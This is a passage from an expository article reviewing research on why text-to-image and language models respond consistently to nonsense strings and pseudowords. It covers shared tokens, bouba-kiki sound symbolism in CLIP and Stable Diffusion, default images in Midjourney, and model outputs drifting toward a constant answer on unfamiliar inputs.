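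Misleading pieces also give the clearest evidence of borrowing. If two items share a token by accident and a model judges them more alike because of it, the token itself must be having an effect. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, found many such accidents in Chinese. Many characters contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the meaning, such as "horse" in the character for "camel". The standard computer encoding stores a character as three bytes and orders characters by radical, so those with the same radical often begin with the same bytes and therefore the same token. But characters with different radicals can also share a first token. In GPT-4o, the characters for "camel" and "tailbone" begin with the same token, although the radical in "tailbone" is "bone".

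Haslett asked three language models from 2023 and 2024 to rate how similar pairs of characters were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The characters in each pair shared a radical, a first token, both or neither. After he accounted for the radical and for how similar the characters are in ordinary use, a shared first token still raised the ratings by about 0.26 points in GPT-4o and 0.74 in Meta's Llama 3.1. In another task, the models picked the odd one out of five characters. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were each more than 40 percentage points less likely to pick a character if it began with the same token as the other four.

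The effect also appears outside Chinese. In *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient* (2025), Haslett, Chan and Hsiao looked at pairs of words in 17 languages, such as the French "aspirine" and "morphine", which share the token "ine". GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 tended to treat even unrelated words as similar if they shared a token. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with an independent measure of relatedness for pairs without a shared token, but only 0.05 for pairs with one. Human readers in the same study were also affected by shared tokens, recognising a word faster after another word that ended in the same token.

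All these items are real words or characters that appear in many contexts in the models' training data, and the shared token still made a difference. A pseudoword has no such history, so its pieces should matter more. Chen and colleagues make the same point, calling tokens the main cue to form that a language model has for a pseudoword. This is an inference, though, and their Italian experiments address the separate question of whether language models use the cue as people do.

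### Separating tokens from letters

Anyone with access to the model could test Millière's account. If "apo" and "plo" produce the birds, the birds should still appear when the rest of the string changes, and disappear when the opening changes. The two spellings on Daras and Dimakis's project page differ only near the end, and they offer a hint that the first prediction is right. Deleting a letter near the start could change how the tokenizer splits the rest of the string, which might be why small deletions sometimes changed the pictures so much.

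This account is less convincing for the other strings taken from the text in DALL-E 2's images. Millière does not identify real words that could explain why "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced bugs or "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea" produced seafood. One could search for such words, but with a large vocabulary in many languages, one could find some for almost any outcome. They would explain the results only if they also predicted what new strings will produce.

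A harder problem is separating the effects of tokens and letters, which nearly always go together. Strings that share a token also share its letters, so an effect of spelling can look like an effect of tokenization. Haslett came closest to separating the two in an experiment with 12 European languages. Four words ended in the same suffix, which the tokenizer kept as a unit. The fifth word sometimes had the same suffix but a different final token. In English, for example, "fermenting" and "captioning" end in the token "ing", but "whimpering" ends in "pering".

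If only the letters mattered, the models should have picked the fifth word as the odd one out about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. They did so when its final token matched those of the other words. When the token differed, the rate rose to 34% for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and to 26% for Llama 3.1. So how a word is split into tokens has an effect of its own, but a different suffix had a larger effect on the two GPT models, which then picked the word over 90% of the time. In most cases they evidently recognised the "ing" in "whimpering" even though it was part of a longer token.

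This experiment still compares different words. A stricter test would keep the same string and change only how it is split into tokens. A program can skip the tokenizer and feed the encoder any sequence of tokens that spells the string, such as "ap", "op" and "loe" instead of pieces that begin with "apo". If the images no longer show birds, the original tokens were responsible. If they still do, the encoder must have recovered the spelling from the new tokens. That is possible, because language models can often work out which letters a token contains, and according to work that Haslett cites, they treat "encodings" and "ENCODINGS" as the same word even though the tokens are entirely different. But a model can learn a real word like that in both forms, and it has had no chance to do so with "Apoploe".

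If "Apoploe" stopped producing birds when split into different tokens, that alone would not show that the original tokens mattered, because an unusual split may simply confuse the encoder. The test would therefore also need real names, such as "Apodidae", split in equally unusual ways. If those still produce birds and "Apoploe" no longer does, the nonsense string depended on its original tokens.

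## The claim that letters and sounds suggest shapes to a model

People have firm intuitions about what some invented words should mean, even when the words contain no obvious piece of a real word. In the best-known experiment, researchers show someone a spiky shape and a rounded one and ask which is "kiki" and which is "bouba". *What does Kiki look like?* (Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven, 2024) cites a 2001 result in which 95% of people gave the name "kiki" to the spiky shape. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had described the same effect in 1929, with "takete" for the spiky shape and "maluma" for the rounded one.

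If a model also associates letters or sounds with shapes, a nonsense string can produce consistent pictures without belonging to a hidden vocabulary or sharing tokens with a particular real word. The pictures would be much less specific, however. Sound symbolism might explain why an invented object has corners, but it is unlikely to explain why DALL-E 2 drew birds for "Apoploe vesrreaitais".

People tend to associate consonants such as "m", "l" and "b" and vowels such as "o" and "u" with round shapes, and sounds such as "t", "k" and "i" with spiky ones. The effect appears in infants as young as four months and in speakers of many languages, although its strength varies. *Hearing Like Humans?* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures from a study of 25 languages in which Japanese speakers matched "bouba" to the rounded shape 89% of the time and "kiki" to the spiky one 95% of the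 time. For Mandarin speakers, the rates were 52% and 54%, close to chance.

Researchers disagree about why people associate certain sounds with certain shapes. They have suggested the acoustics of speech, the movements of the mouth, the physical properties of round and spiky objects, and the shapes of the letters. Most of these explanations require a body or a sense of hearing, which CLIP lacks. It could still learn the association from its training captions and pictures, because the same pattern appears to some extent in English nouns for objects. For a model that reads text, "sound symbolism" can therefore mean only a link between shapes and the letters that spell certain sounds.

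### Scoring words from round to sharp

In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Morris Alper and Hadar Averbuch-Elor of Tel Aviv University report strong evidence for the effect in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They sorted letters into two classes based on earlier research on people. The sharp class has the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x and the vowels e and i. The round class has the consonants b, d, g, m, n and l and the vowels o and u. They treated "a" as neutral, and it can appear in words of either class.

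Each of their pseudowords has three syllables, the last a repeat of the first, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". The sharp and round classes each have 18 syllables, made from six consonants and three vowels. All the syllables in a word come from the same class, so the 18 × 18 choices for the first two syllables give 324 sharp pseudowords and 324 round ones.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor inserted each pseudoword into the prompt "a 3D rendering of a ... shaped object" and computed its embedding with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They then embedded 20 adjectives in a similar prompt. Ten have to do with sharpness, such as "spiky", "jagged" and "angular", and ten with roundness, such as "plump", "smooth" and "circular". With e(·) for an embedding scaled to length 1, they computed a direction d and gave each pseudoword w a geometric score γ(w):

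d = Σ e(sharp adjective) − Σ e(round adjective)

γ(w) = e(w) · d / ‖d‖

The subtraction cancels most of what the adjectives share, such as the effect of the words "3D rendering", and leaves a direction that runs from round to sharp. The score is the pseudoword's position along that direction.

For a toy example with two dimensions and one adjective on each side, let "spiky" be (0.8, 0.6) and "round" be (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting "round" from "spiky" gives (0.2, −0.2), which becomes (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. If "kitaki" is (0.96, 0.28), its score is 0.71 × 0.96 − 0.71 × 0.28 = 0.48. If "bodubo" is (0.8, 0.6), its score is 0.14. Both scores are positive, but the results depend only on the order of the scores, which places "kitaki" closer to the sharp end than "bodubo".

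The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen sharp pseudoword scores higher than a randomly chosen round one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Alper and Averbuch-Elor also ran the test in reverse, subtracting the summed embeddings of the round pseudowords from those of the sharp ones and scoring the adjectives along the resulting direction. The table shows both results, along with those for other image generators and for encoders that learned from text alone.

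| Model | AUC for pseudowords | AUC for adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| DeepFloyd-IF (image generator) | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Kandinsky (image generator) | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| MPNet (text only) | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| DistilRoBERTa (text only) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| MiniLM (text only) | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| ALBERT (text only) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

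For the pseudowords, the paper also reports a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.39 for CLIP and 0.34 for Stable Diffusion. These values add no evidence beyond the AUC, because with two classes of equal size, τ is about 0.71 × (2 × AUC − 1) and cannot exceed 0.71.

The result for CLIP also held with eight other prompts, where the AUC for pseudowords ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. The famous pair "kiki" and "bouba" was less stable than the average over hundreds of words. With the main prompt, "kiki" ranked 52 percentile points closer to the sharp end than "bouba", but with the prompt "a ... item" it ranked 35 points closer to the round end.

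The adjective results look almost perfect, but they come from only 20 words and may partly reflect spelling. When Alper and Averbuch-Elor ranked about 5,500 English nouns in the same way, CLIP's sharp end included "task" and "asker", and its round end included "loudmouth" and "lord". These words are closer to the pseudowords in their letters than to any shape in their meaning. Spelling can't fully explain the adjective results, since "soft" and "plush" contain several sharp letters and "rugged" contains several round ones. Stable Diffusion's noun list was more convincing, with "shard", "kite" and "hexagon" at the sharp end and "butterball", "yolk" and "doughboy" at the round end.

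### Do the pictures differ?

To score Stable Diffusion, Alper and Averbuch-Elor generated 50 images for each pseudoword, embedded them with CLIP's image encoder and averaged the embeddings. The AUC of 0.74 is therefore based on the generated images, although it still depends on CLIP and the chosen adjectives.

As a check that needs neither, they ran a standard corner-detection program on all 32,400 pictures. It found an average of 12.75 corners in pictures for sharp pseudowords and 11.47 in pictures for round ones. This is direct evidence that the letters affect the drawing, but the difference is only about one corner per picture. Their significance test also treats the 50 pictures for each pseudoword as independent, which overstates how certain the difference is.

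They then asked people to match pictures to words. The pictures were the most typical of each set of 50, which made the task easier. In the first version, 100 participants had to decide which picture came from "kiki" and which from "bouba", and they were right 73% of the time. The 47 who didn't already know of the effect were still right 70% of the time. Another 75 participants did the same for random pairs of a sharp and a round pseudoword and were right 55% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

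Alper and Averbuch-Elor also fitted a regression to these answers and reported success probabilities of 89% and 78%. Those figures come from the regression's intercept, whose meaning depends on how the questions are coded, so the raw rates are a safer guide to the effect's size.

Stable Diffusion probably didn't learn about "kiki" and "bouba" from descriptions of the psychological experiment. A search of about two billion captions from its training data found only 12 that contained both words, after excluding a West African name. Prompts that mentioned the experiment did not produce sensible pictures of it. Such descriptions also could not explain the results for hundreds of other pseudowords.

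Resemblance to real words is harder to rule out as an explanation. For example, "donudo", one of the round pseudowords, resembles "doughnut". Alper and Averbuch-Elor note that such strings may produce pictures reminiscent of the real object, and they removed pseudowords close to English words from the survey. But the AUC scores cover all 648 pseudowords. If enough round pseudowords resemble the names of round things, some of the effect comes from those names rather than from a general association between letters and shapes.

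### Choosing a word for a drawing

In the human experiment, participants see a drawing and choose a word for it. Verhoef and colleagues, at Leiden University, gave four models a similar task. They used 17 pairs of drawings: Köhler's original pair, eight pairs from later experiments with people, and eight new ones. A program made each new pair by placing ten random points in a circle and joining them with smooth curves in one drawing and straight lines in the other. The two drawings differ in little else, so a difference in a model's answers must come from the curves and corners.

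For each drawing, the models chose among 36 syllables from an earlier experiment with people. Those expected to suggest roundness combine m, n or l with "oo", "oh" or "ah", and those expected to suggest spikes combine t, k or p with "ee", "ay" or "uh". The remaining syllables mix the two kinds of sound. Like people, CLIP and GPT-4o chose round-sounding consonants and vowels less often for the jagged drawings, but ViLT and BLIP2 did not.

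The effect weakened when Verhoef and colleagues changed the analysis or the task. It was no longer significant when they used CLIP's probabilities for all 36 syllables instead of only the highest. With two-syllable words, CLIP's top choices still leaned in the expected direction, but GPT-4o answered "nohmoh" for 25 of the 33 drawings, 12 jagged and 13 curved. BLIP2 chose only sharp syllables, whatever the drawing. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024) similarly reports that agreement with people varied between models, and that associations with size were easier for the models than associations with shape.

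Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef returned to the question with a larger test of CLIP alone in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (2025). They compared two versions of CLIP, one with an older type of image encoder called ResNet and one with a vision transformer (ViT). They used the same 17 pairs of drawings and ten prompts. The labels came from four sets: the classic words such as "bouba" and "takete", 162 two-syllable pseudowords, Alper and Averbuch-Elor's three-syllable pseudowords, and the same 20 real adjectives.

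Each drawing received the label with the highest probability. A pair counted as correct only if the curved drawing received a round label and the jagged drawing a sharp one. Random choices between the two classes would get a quarter of pairs right. The two versions succeeded on roughly 80% of pairs with the adjectives but were mostly at chance with the pseudowords. A few combinations did better, such as ViT with the two-syllable words and the prompt "This drawing is ...", but no set of pseudowords worked reliably across prompts.

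CLIP matched the same line drawings with the adjectives "spiky" and "smooth" well enough, so the drawings can't be the main reason for the failure. Verhoef and colleagues had worried that such simple drawings might be too unlike the realistic pictures in the training data.

The spelling of the pseudowords may also be a problem. The two-syllable words come from an experiment in which people also heard them, and their spelling mixes the letter classes that Alper and Averbuch-Elor used. "Noh" is a round syllable with the sharp letter "h", and "puh" is a sharp syllable with the round letter "u". A model that had learned associations with letters, but not with sounds, could easily fail on these words. This would not explain why CLIP also failed on "kitaki" and "bodubo", which each use letters from only one class.

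There is a better objection to using only the top label. CLIP tended to pick the same few labels for many different drawings, and a label that scores highly with every drawing can hide a small difference between the curved and jagged versions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues chose the top label because it had produced the stronger effect in the earlier study, where the full set of probabilities showed none. A more sensitive measure would be the change in each pseudoword's similarity within a pair:

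Δ(w) = cos(w, jagged drawing) − cos(w, curved drawing)

This removes any general preference for a word. An AUC computed this way could be compared with the 0.77 from the adjective direction, but none of these studies reports that comparison.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also placed the two drawings of a pair side by side and used Grad-CAM to estimate how much each region of the picture contributed to its similarity score with a label. If CLIP associates "kiki" with spikes, the jagged side should contribute more. Neither version of CLIP reliably beat chance on "bouba" with "kiki" or "maluma" with "takete". On the larger sets, ViT favoured the correct side for real adjectives but not for pseudowords. ResNet favoured the curved side for every kind of word, even real adjectives, so its result is weak evidence about pseudowords in particular.

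The attention maps are weaker evidence than the label probabilities. When the drawings swapped places, the models favoured the same drawing only about three-quarters of the time. The highlighted regions were also mostly the centres of shapes or empty background rather than edges or corners, so summing over them gives a rough measure of which drawing a word goes with.

### A replication in Japanese

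If CLIP and Stable Diffusion had learned the association that people have, the same probe should work in Japanese, whose speakers show the effect strongly. In *Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models*, Iida and Funakura (2024) ran the probe on Japanese versions of both models. They translated the prompts and adjectives and left out the letters "x" and "l", which have no clear Japanese equivalent. Neither model showed the effect, with an AUC for pseudowords of 0.51 for Stable Diffusion and 0.43 for CLIP.

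In the usual bouba-kiki pattern, "p" and "s" are sharp and "g" is round, but the models scored "p" and "s" towards the round end and "g" towards the sharp end. Iida and Funakura connect this with ideophones, a large class of Japanese words that imitate what they describe. "Pocha-pocha" means chubby and "puyo-puyo" means fat, while "giza-giza" means serrated and "gotsu-gotsu" means rugged. The models may therefore have learned their associations from Japanese vocabulary.

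This would be strong evidence that the probe records facts about a language. But like the bird-family explanation of "Apoploe", this explanation came after the results, so it needs a new test. One could predict a score for each syllable from a list of ideophones, then check whether the models' scores match.

Another, simpler explanation is that the Japanese direction was a poor measure. Iida and Funakura found that the summed vectors for round and sharp adjectives had a cosine similarity of 0.98 in Japanese, compared with 0.93 in English. If both vectors have length 1, the difference between them has length √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.20 in Japanese and √(2 − 2 × 0.93) ≈ 0.37 in English. Peculiarities of single adjectives distort a smaller difference more easily.

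The Japanese lists were also uneven, with ten round adjectives and eight sharp ones. Because the method subtracts sums instead of averages, the features that all the adjectives share do not fully cancel out of the direction. The reverse test avoids this problem because it uses equal numbers of round and sharp pseudowords. On that test, Japanese CLIP scored 0.69, above chance, while Japanese Stable Diffusion scored only 0.37. The replication thus casts doubt on a universal effect, but it does not show that Japanese CLIP lacks the association.

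Alper and Averbuch-Elor had found positive results in other languages with a multilingual version of Kandinsky. The AUC for pseudowords was 0.60 in Hungarian, 0.67 in Indonesian, 0.69 in Finnish and 0.73 in Lithuanian. All four languages use the Latin alphabet, so associations with letters could carry over from English. The Japanese test used Japanese script, in which "pi" and "po" are separate characters with no shared letter "p".

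### Where the studies disagree

Alper and Averbuch-Elor's test of CLIP uses only text. It passes both the pseudowords and the adjectives through the text encoder, so an AUC of 0.77 means that "kitaki" tends to be closer than "bodubo" to words like "spiky". If English words for spiky things contain certain letters more often, training on English could produce this result without any link between a sound and a visible shape.

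The results from text-only encoders support this explanation. MPNet and DistilRoBERTa, which were trained without pictures, scored 0.76 and 0.74 on the pseudowords, almost the same as CLIP. Pictures may still add something, because CLIP did much better on the adjectives. The two smaller text encoders scored close to chance, so evidently not every model learns the regularity. Alper and Averbuch-Elor call the text-only results mixed and leave open how much text and pictures each contribute.

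Kouwenhoven and colleagues accept that the earlier work shows a relationship between word forms and concepts of roundness and jaggedness, but they dispute that CLIP connects an unfamiliar word with a visible shape as people do. Alper and Averbuch-Elor can reply that they never claimed it does. They write that they do not assume the models imitate human cognition, and that their results fit either memorised associations between letters and shapes or some deeper grasp of the sounds.

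This reply is fair, and the Stable Diffusion pictures support it. If the text encoder places "kitaki" slightly closer to "spiky", the generator will draw something slightly spikier, because it learned to draw from the encoder's vectors. A spelling pattern can therefore affect a picture without the model matching a sound to a shape. But the reply also reduces the claim to a small statistical tendency, which people noticed in only 55% of random pairs.

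It is unclear why the same tendency did not help CLIP choose words for drawings. If "kitaki" is close to "spiky", and "spiky" is close to jagged drawings, one would expect at least a small effect. The effect may have been too small for a test based on the top label to detect, or the results may differ because the models do. Alper and Averbuch-Elor used a version of OpenCLIP whose text encoder alone has 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the whole CLIP model in Verhoef and colleagues' study has 151 million. None of these studies ran both kinds of test on the same model, so the method, the model or both could explain the disagreement.

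### Models that take speech as input

Recordings let researchers test sounds separately from letters. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) used written and spoken versions of 8,052 imitative words from four languages and 2,930 pseudowords. It reports that multimodal language models' intuitions are consistent with earlier linguistic research on several dimensions of meaning, such as sharp versus round. Tsai and colleagues object that language models generated the labels, and that models may have memorised the real words. Agreement with model-generated labels could show only that one language model's associations resemble another's.

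Tsai and colleagues instead compared people's ratings with those of eight models that accept speech. In their largest test, the models rated recordings of 536 pseudowords for roundness and for pointedness on a seven-point scale. Ratings from the best model, Qwen3-Omni, had a correlation of 0.47 with the human ratings. The highest possible value was about 0.84, because people don't agree perfectly with one another. Three of the eight models showed no significant correlation. People's ratings followed spectral tilt, the balance of low and high frequencies in a sound, much more closely than any model's did.

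In a simpler test, the models were given a recording of "bouba" or "kiki" and had to call it rounded or pointed. The results show that a bias can look like sound symbolism. MiniCPM-o-4.5 called "bouba" rounded 90% of the time, but it also called "kiki" rounded 84% of the time. Qwen3-Omni answered "rounded" in 89% of trials when that option came first but in only 45% when it came second.

GPT-Audio-1.5 got both words right every time with English instructions. But its answers on the 536 pseudowords had a correlation of only 0.23 with people's answers, so it probably recognised the famous pair rather than judging it by sound.

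Four of the models also accept pictures, and Tsai and colleagues asked them to match the two recordings to a rounded and a pointed shape. The three models with publicly available weights failed or did only slightly better than chance. One of them, Gemma4-E4B, always picked whichever shape came first. When rating shapes without sound, all four models closely matched people's ratings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so the failures were not caused by how the models process images.

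The fourth model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, matched both words perfectly, whereas people in the same ten languages were right 81% of the time for "bouba" and 62% for "kiki". Its correlation with people on the 536 pseudowords was only 0.39, and Tsai and colleagues suspect that it also recognised the words. The experiment is famous enough to appear many times in a large language model's training data. Repeating the matching task with recordings of unfamiliar pseudowords would show whether Gemini can match words to shapes by sound.

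## The claim that models fall back on a default response

In one of Verhoef and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o matched most of the drawings with the same invented word. Answers that hardly vary between drawings reveal little about what the model associates with each one. The fourth explanation applies the same reasoning to nonsense strings. It holds that a model often doesn't interpret an unfamiliar string at all and only produces a default response. If an image generator draws birds when given a nonsense string, the birds may reflect the generator's default rather than anything about the string.

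A default differs from an association because unrelated strings share it. For a string s and a subject c, such as birds, the evidence for an association is the difference

P(c | s) − P(c | unrelated strings)

Suppose an image generator draws birds in 90% of its pictures for "Apoploe vesrreaitais". If it draws birds for only 5% of unrelated gibberish, the string clearly matters. If it draws them for 85% of unrelated gibberish, nearly all of the birds are a default response. Repeating the same prompt measures only the 90% rate, however consistent the pictures are. Measuring the rate for unrelated gibberish requires other strings, ideally controls matched to the original in length and letters.

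The default explanation predicts that different strings will have much the same effect, whereas the other three predict different effects because the strings contain different hidden words, pieces or sounds.

### Default images in Midjourney

Simonen and colleagues looked for this kind of sameness in Midjourney. They first tried ambiguous words and e-mail addresses, which rarely led to default images. Random strings and emojis often did, but the researchers excluded these because people who type them seldom expect a meaningful picture. They chose 130 prompts that a user might enter but that probably appeared rarely or never in the model's training data.

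| Category | Number of prompts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or invented names | 20 | Shelan Creswell, Kaithis Vornex |
| Altered words | 20 | Greagoft, Shuttagolt |
| Web addresses | 20 | www.quora.com |
| Finnish and Tagalog words | 40 | hevonen (horse), gubat (forest) |
| Glitch tokens, which provoke odd behaviour in language models | 10 | PsyNetMessage |
| Abbreviations and short letter strings | 20 | bcd, fkeriw |

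Many of these prompts have a meaning. "Hevonen", for example, is Finnish for "horse", so the study concerns text unfamiliar to the model, whether or not it is nonsense.

Midjourney 6.1 generated four pictures for each prompt, 520 in all. Two of the researchers grouped the pictures on a digital canvas by how alike they looked, and discussed the groups until they had decided which pictures were defaults. They identified ten recurring images. One of the most common, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird where a hat would be.

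The altered words are weak evidence by themselves. All 20 begin with either "Grea" or "Shutta", so an image that recurred only among them could come from a shared piece of a real word. The same images also appeared across categories, which is stronger evidence because a Finnish noun, a web address and an invented surname have no obvious piece in common.

A more serious complication is that all the pictures in the main test came from one seed, the number that determines a generator's random starting point. When Simonen and colleagues changed the seed, the same prompt gave different default images. These shared some motifs with the originals, but a viewer might not connect the two sets. Part of the resemblance among the pictures therefore comes from their common starting point, not from how the model treats unfamiliar text. Generating images of familiar words from the same seed would show how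 large that part is.

Simonen and colleagues combined "kinkku", the Finnish word for ham, with phrases such as "oil on canvas" and "in the style of cubism". The style changed but the default motif stayed. Daras and Dimakis had counted the same behaviour in the supposed words of DALL-E 2 as evidence for a vocabulary. Since default images behave this way too, their cartoon birds could reflect either a vocabulary or a default response.

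A single default can't explain what Daras and Dimakis got from DALL-E 2, because different strings produced birds, vegetables and seafood. Birds are a common default motif in Midjourney, but that is a different model, so its default may not explain the birds in DALL-E 2. A model with several defaults might produce all of these subjects, as Midjourney's ten images suggest, but then each string should sometimes produce the other strings' subjects. Daras and Dimakis report no such overlap except between birds and insects.

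When longer prompts contained both known and unknown terms, Midjourney drew the known ones, and the default images mostly disappeared. Joining two unfamiliar prompts still produced default images, but when the researchers joined all 20 from a category, the ten default images became rare.

### Default images in real use

To see whether ordinary users encounter default images, Simonen and colleagues collected about 6.3 million prompts from Midjourney's Discord channels. They removed duplicates and prompts longer than 25 characters, which left 189,432 prompts and 757,728 pictures from July 2022 to March 2025.

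A program embedded the pictures with CLIP and formed groups of at least three pictures with a cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) of up to 0.1. The researchers then discarded groups whose prompts were alike, either because one word occurred in half of them or because the average similarity of the prompts' embeddings was above 0.3. Without this step, "dog" and "labrador" would have counted as unrelated prompts with the same picture.

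This left 4,715 groups with 36,243 pictures, or about 4.8% of the collection. Simonen and colleagues warn against treating this as the rate for all of Midjourney, because it covers only short prompts and depends on their thresholds.

Even for short prompts, the figure could be too high or too low. At least half of the groups had no more than five pictures, and the filters can't distinguish a default from a category that several strings suggest. For example, two invented women's names might both produce a portrait because they look like women's names, which would be Millière's evocative prompting. On the other hand, most users' pictures start from random seeds, which makes the motifs blend together and real defaults harder to find. None of the ten images from the first experiment reappeared in the collection.

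The motifs changed as Midjourney developed. Earlier versions often fell back on balloons, butterflies, fish, floating islands or simple arrangements of colour. Some defaults in version 5 resembled surrealist paintings or cartoonish grotesques, and later defaults were more intricate, with many portraits of women. Versions 3 and 4 shared some motifs, and versions 6.0 and 6.1 produced very similar pictures for the same prompt. The changes between versions would be expected if defaults reflect each version's training, and are hard to reconcile with the strings having fixed meanings.

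In a survey, 48 people rated four pictures, each shown beside a prompt, on a scale from 1 (strongly dissatisfied) to 7 (strongly satisfied). Simonen and colleagues had generated two of the pictures after secretly replacing part of the prompt with an invented word.

| What Midjourney received | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The prompt as shown | 4.6 |
| An invented word instead of "raven" | 4.9 |
| An invented word instead of "leaves and flowers" | 2.6 |
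| A prompt that triggers default images | 2.4 |

Each condition had only one picture, so the ratings reflect these particular pictures as much as defaults in general. One prompt described a woman with a black raven on top of her head, and the picture looked almost as if a raven could be there. A woman with a bird on her head is also Midjourney's most recognisable default, so the model may have matched the prompt by accident. Someone who saw only that picture could easily conclude that the invented word meant "raven".

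### Why the output can drift towards a constant

Researchers have often assumed that neural networks behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern in many cases. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs moved towards one constant answer. This was usually close to the best answer that a model could give without looking at the input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution. With yᵢ for the correct answers in N training examples and L for the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, it is

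c* = the value of c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

The constant depends on the loss. With squared error, c* is the average of the correct answers. For an ordinary classifier, it is the frequency of each class, so a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs would give each a probability of 50%.

One of their experiments shows how this can affect a model's choices. The model saw pictures from ten equally common classes and predicted the reward for naming each class or for abstaining. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. If the model ignores the picture, the average reward for naming any particular class is

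0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The constant answer is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a model that reverts to it abstains. The model abstained more often as Kang and colleagues added more noise to pictures of cars.

A simplified calculation shows why a weaker signal has this effect. Suppose the fixed part of the network contributes −3.5 to the predicted reward for "car", and a clear photograph of a car adds 4.4. The total is 0.9, so the model answers "car". If noise cuts the photograph's contribution to a quarter, or 1.1, the total falls to −2.4, and abstaining becomes the better choice.

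In a real network, this weakening happens over several layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming vector φ(x) by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector b, called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. Training adapts the weights to the few directions in which the vectors for training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input's vector lies partly outside those directions, so Wφ(x) tends to be smaller, and this shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. The biases stay the same for every input and increasingly determine the output. Kang and colleagues confirmed that the biases lead to an output close to c* by replacing the signal at a late layer with zeros.

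The pattern held across eight datasets, but it had exceptions. Digit images altered to fool a classifier produced larger internal vectors than ordinary digits, and the outputs moved away from the constant. Optimised gibberish might do the same, since a search also selects it for its effect on the model.

The other exception was a model that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, as expected, but speckled noise raised them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise contained a cue that the model could use, even though the noise was unrelated to age. For the same reason, a model could depart from its default response when a nonsense string contains part of a species name.

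### How far this applies to generators

Kang and colleagues tested models that choose a class or predict a number, not models that generate text or images. Nearly all of their inputs were images. The one test with text used reviews by Amazon customers who were not in the training data, and such reviews are far from gibberish. Their explanation may also apply to generative models, but the constant output would have to take a different form.

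Midjourney's default pictures are sharp and detailed, so they are not an average of all its training pictures, which would be a blur. But a diffusion model could still work from the half-finished picture without using the caption, removing noise in whatever way suited its training pictures in general. This should produce a wide variety of pictures, as an empty prompt would, and not the same woman with a bird. The recurring motifs therefore need some further cause, which might be the shared seed or a slight response common to all unfamiliar strings that guidance then exaggerates.

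Simonen and colleagues could not test these ideas because Midjourney's model and training data are not public. They offer a metaphor in which known concepts are mountains in the model's internal space and default images come from the plains between them, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

The evidence for language models is more direct. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a language model to a task. They found that the models' wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the answers paired with other unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. If developers pair such questions with "I don't know", the model becomes more likely to give that answer to new unfamiliar questions. Developers can therefore set a model's default response,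 deliberately or not.

### What language models write without a topic

Even if a prompt supplies no topic, a language model's own first words soon give it one to continue, so its default is a range of likely texts. If it instead reverted to a constant prediction at every step, it would pick tokens by their overall frequency and produce a jumble of common words.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, measured that range for 16 models from four families. They used 36 prompts that specify no subject, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", along with some that consist only of punctuation. They left out the chat template, the standard markers that show which text comes from a user. Each model produced 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and another language model labelled their topics.

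The texts covered subjects from cooking to archaeology, but each model family had its own tendencies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of cases and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models favoured literature, but wrote about it in only 9.1% of cases. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6% of cases, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou attribute to Qwen's training data.

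Some outputs eventually repeated a phrase over and over, usually until they reached the length limit. This happened in 10.3% of Qwen's texts and 1.9% of DeepSeek's. GPT-OSS tended to repeat formatting, while Qwen repeated conversational phrases such as "let me know".

These prompts are vague rather than nonsensical, so the study doesn't show what the models would write after a random string. It does provide a baseline for such a test. If GPT-OSS responded to "xqvzkt" with a program, this would be weak evidence that the string is related to programming, because more than a quarter of the texts it writes in response to the vague prompts are about programming. The same caution applies when a vision model describes a picture it wasn't given.

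The default response also depends on the format. When Kwon and Zou restored the chat template, the models often responded to a vague prompt by asking what the user wanted to discuss. A model can therefore have different defaults as a plain text generator and as a chatbot, and results from one setting may not apply to the other.

### Known and unknown names

Asking for clarification would be a useful default response to nonsense, but it requires the model to distinguish unfamiliar input from familiar input. Some models appear to do this for names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal vectors into components called features. They found that some features were active for people, films and other things the model could recall facts about, and that different features were active for things it could not recall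 facts about.

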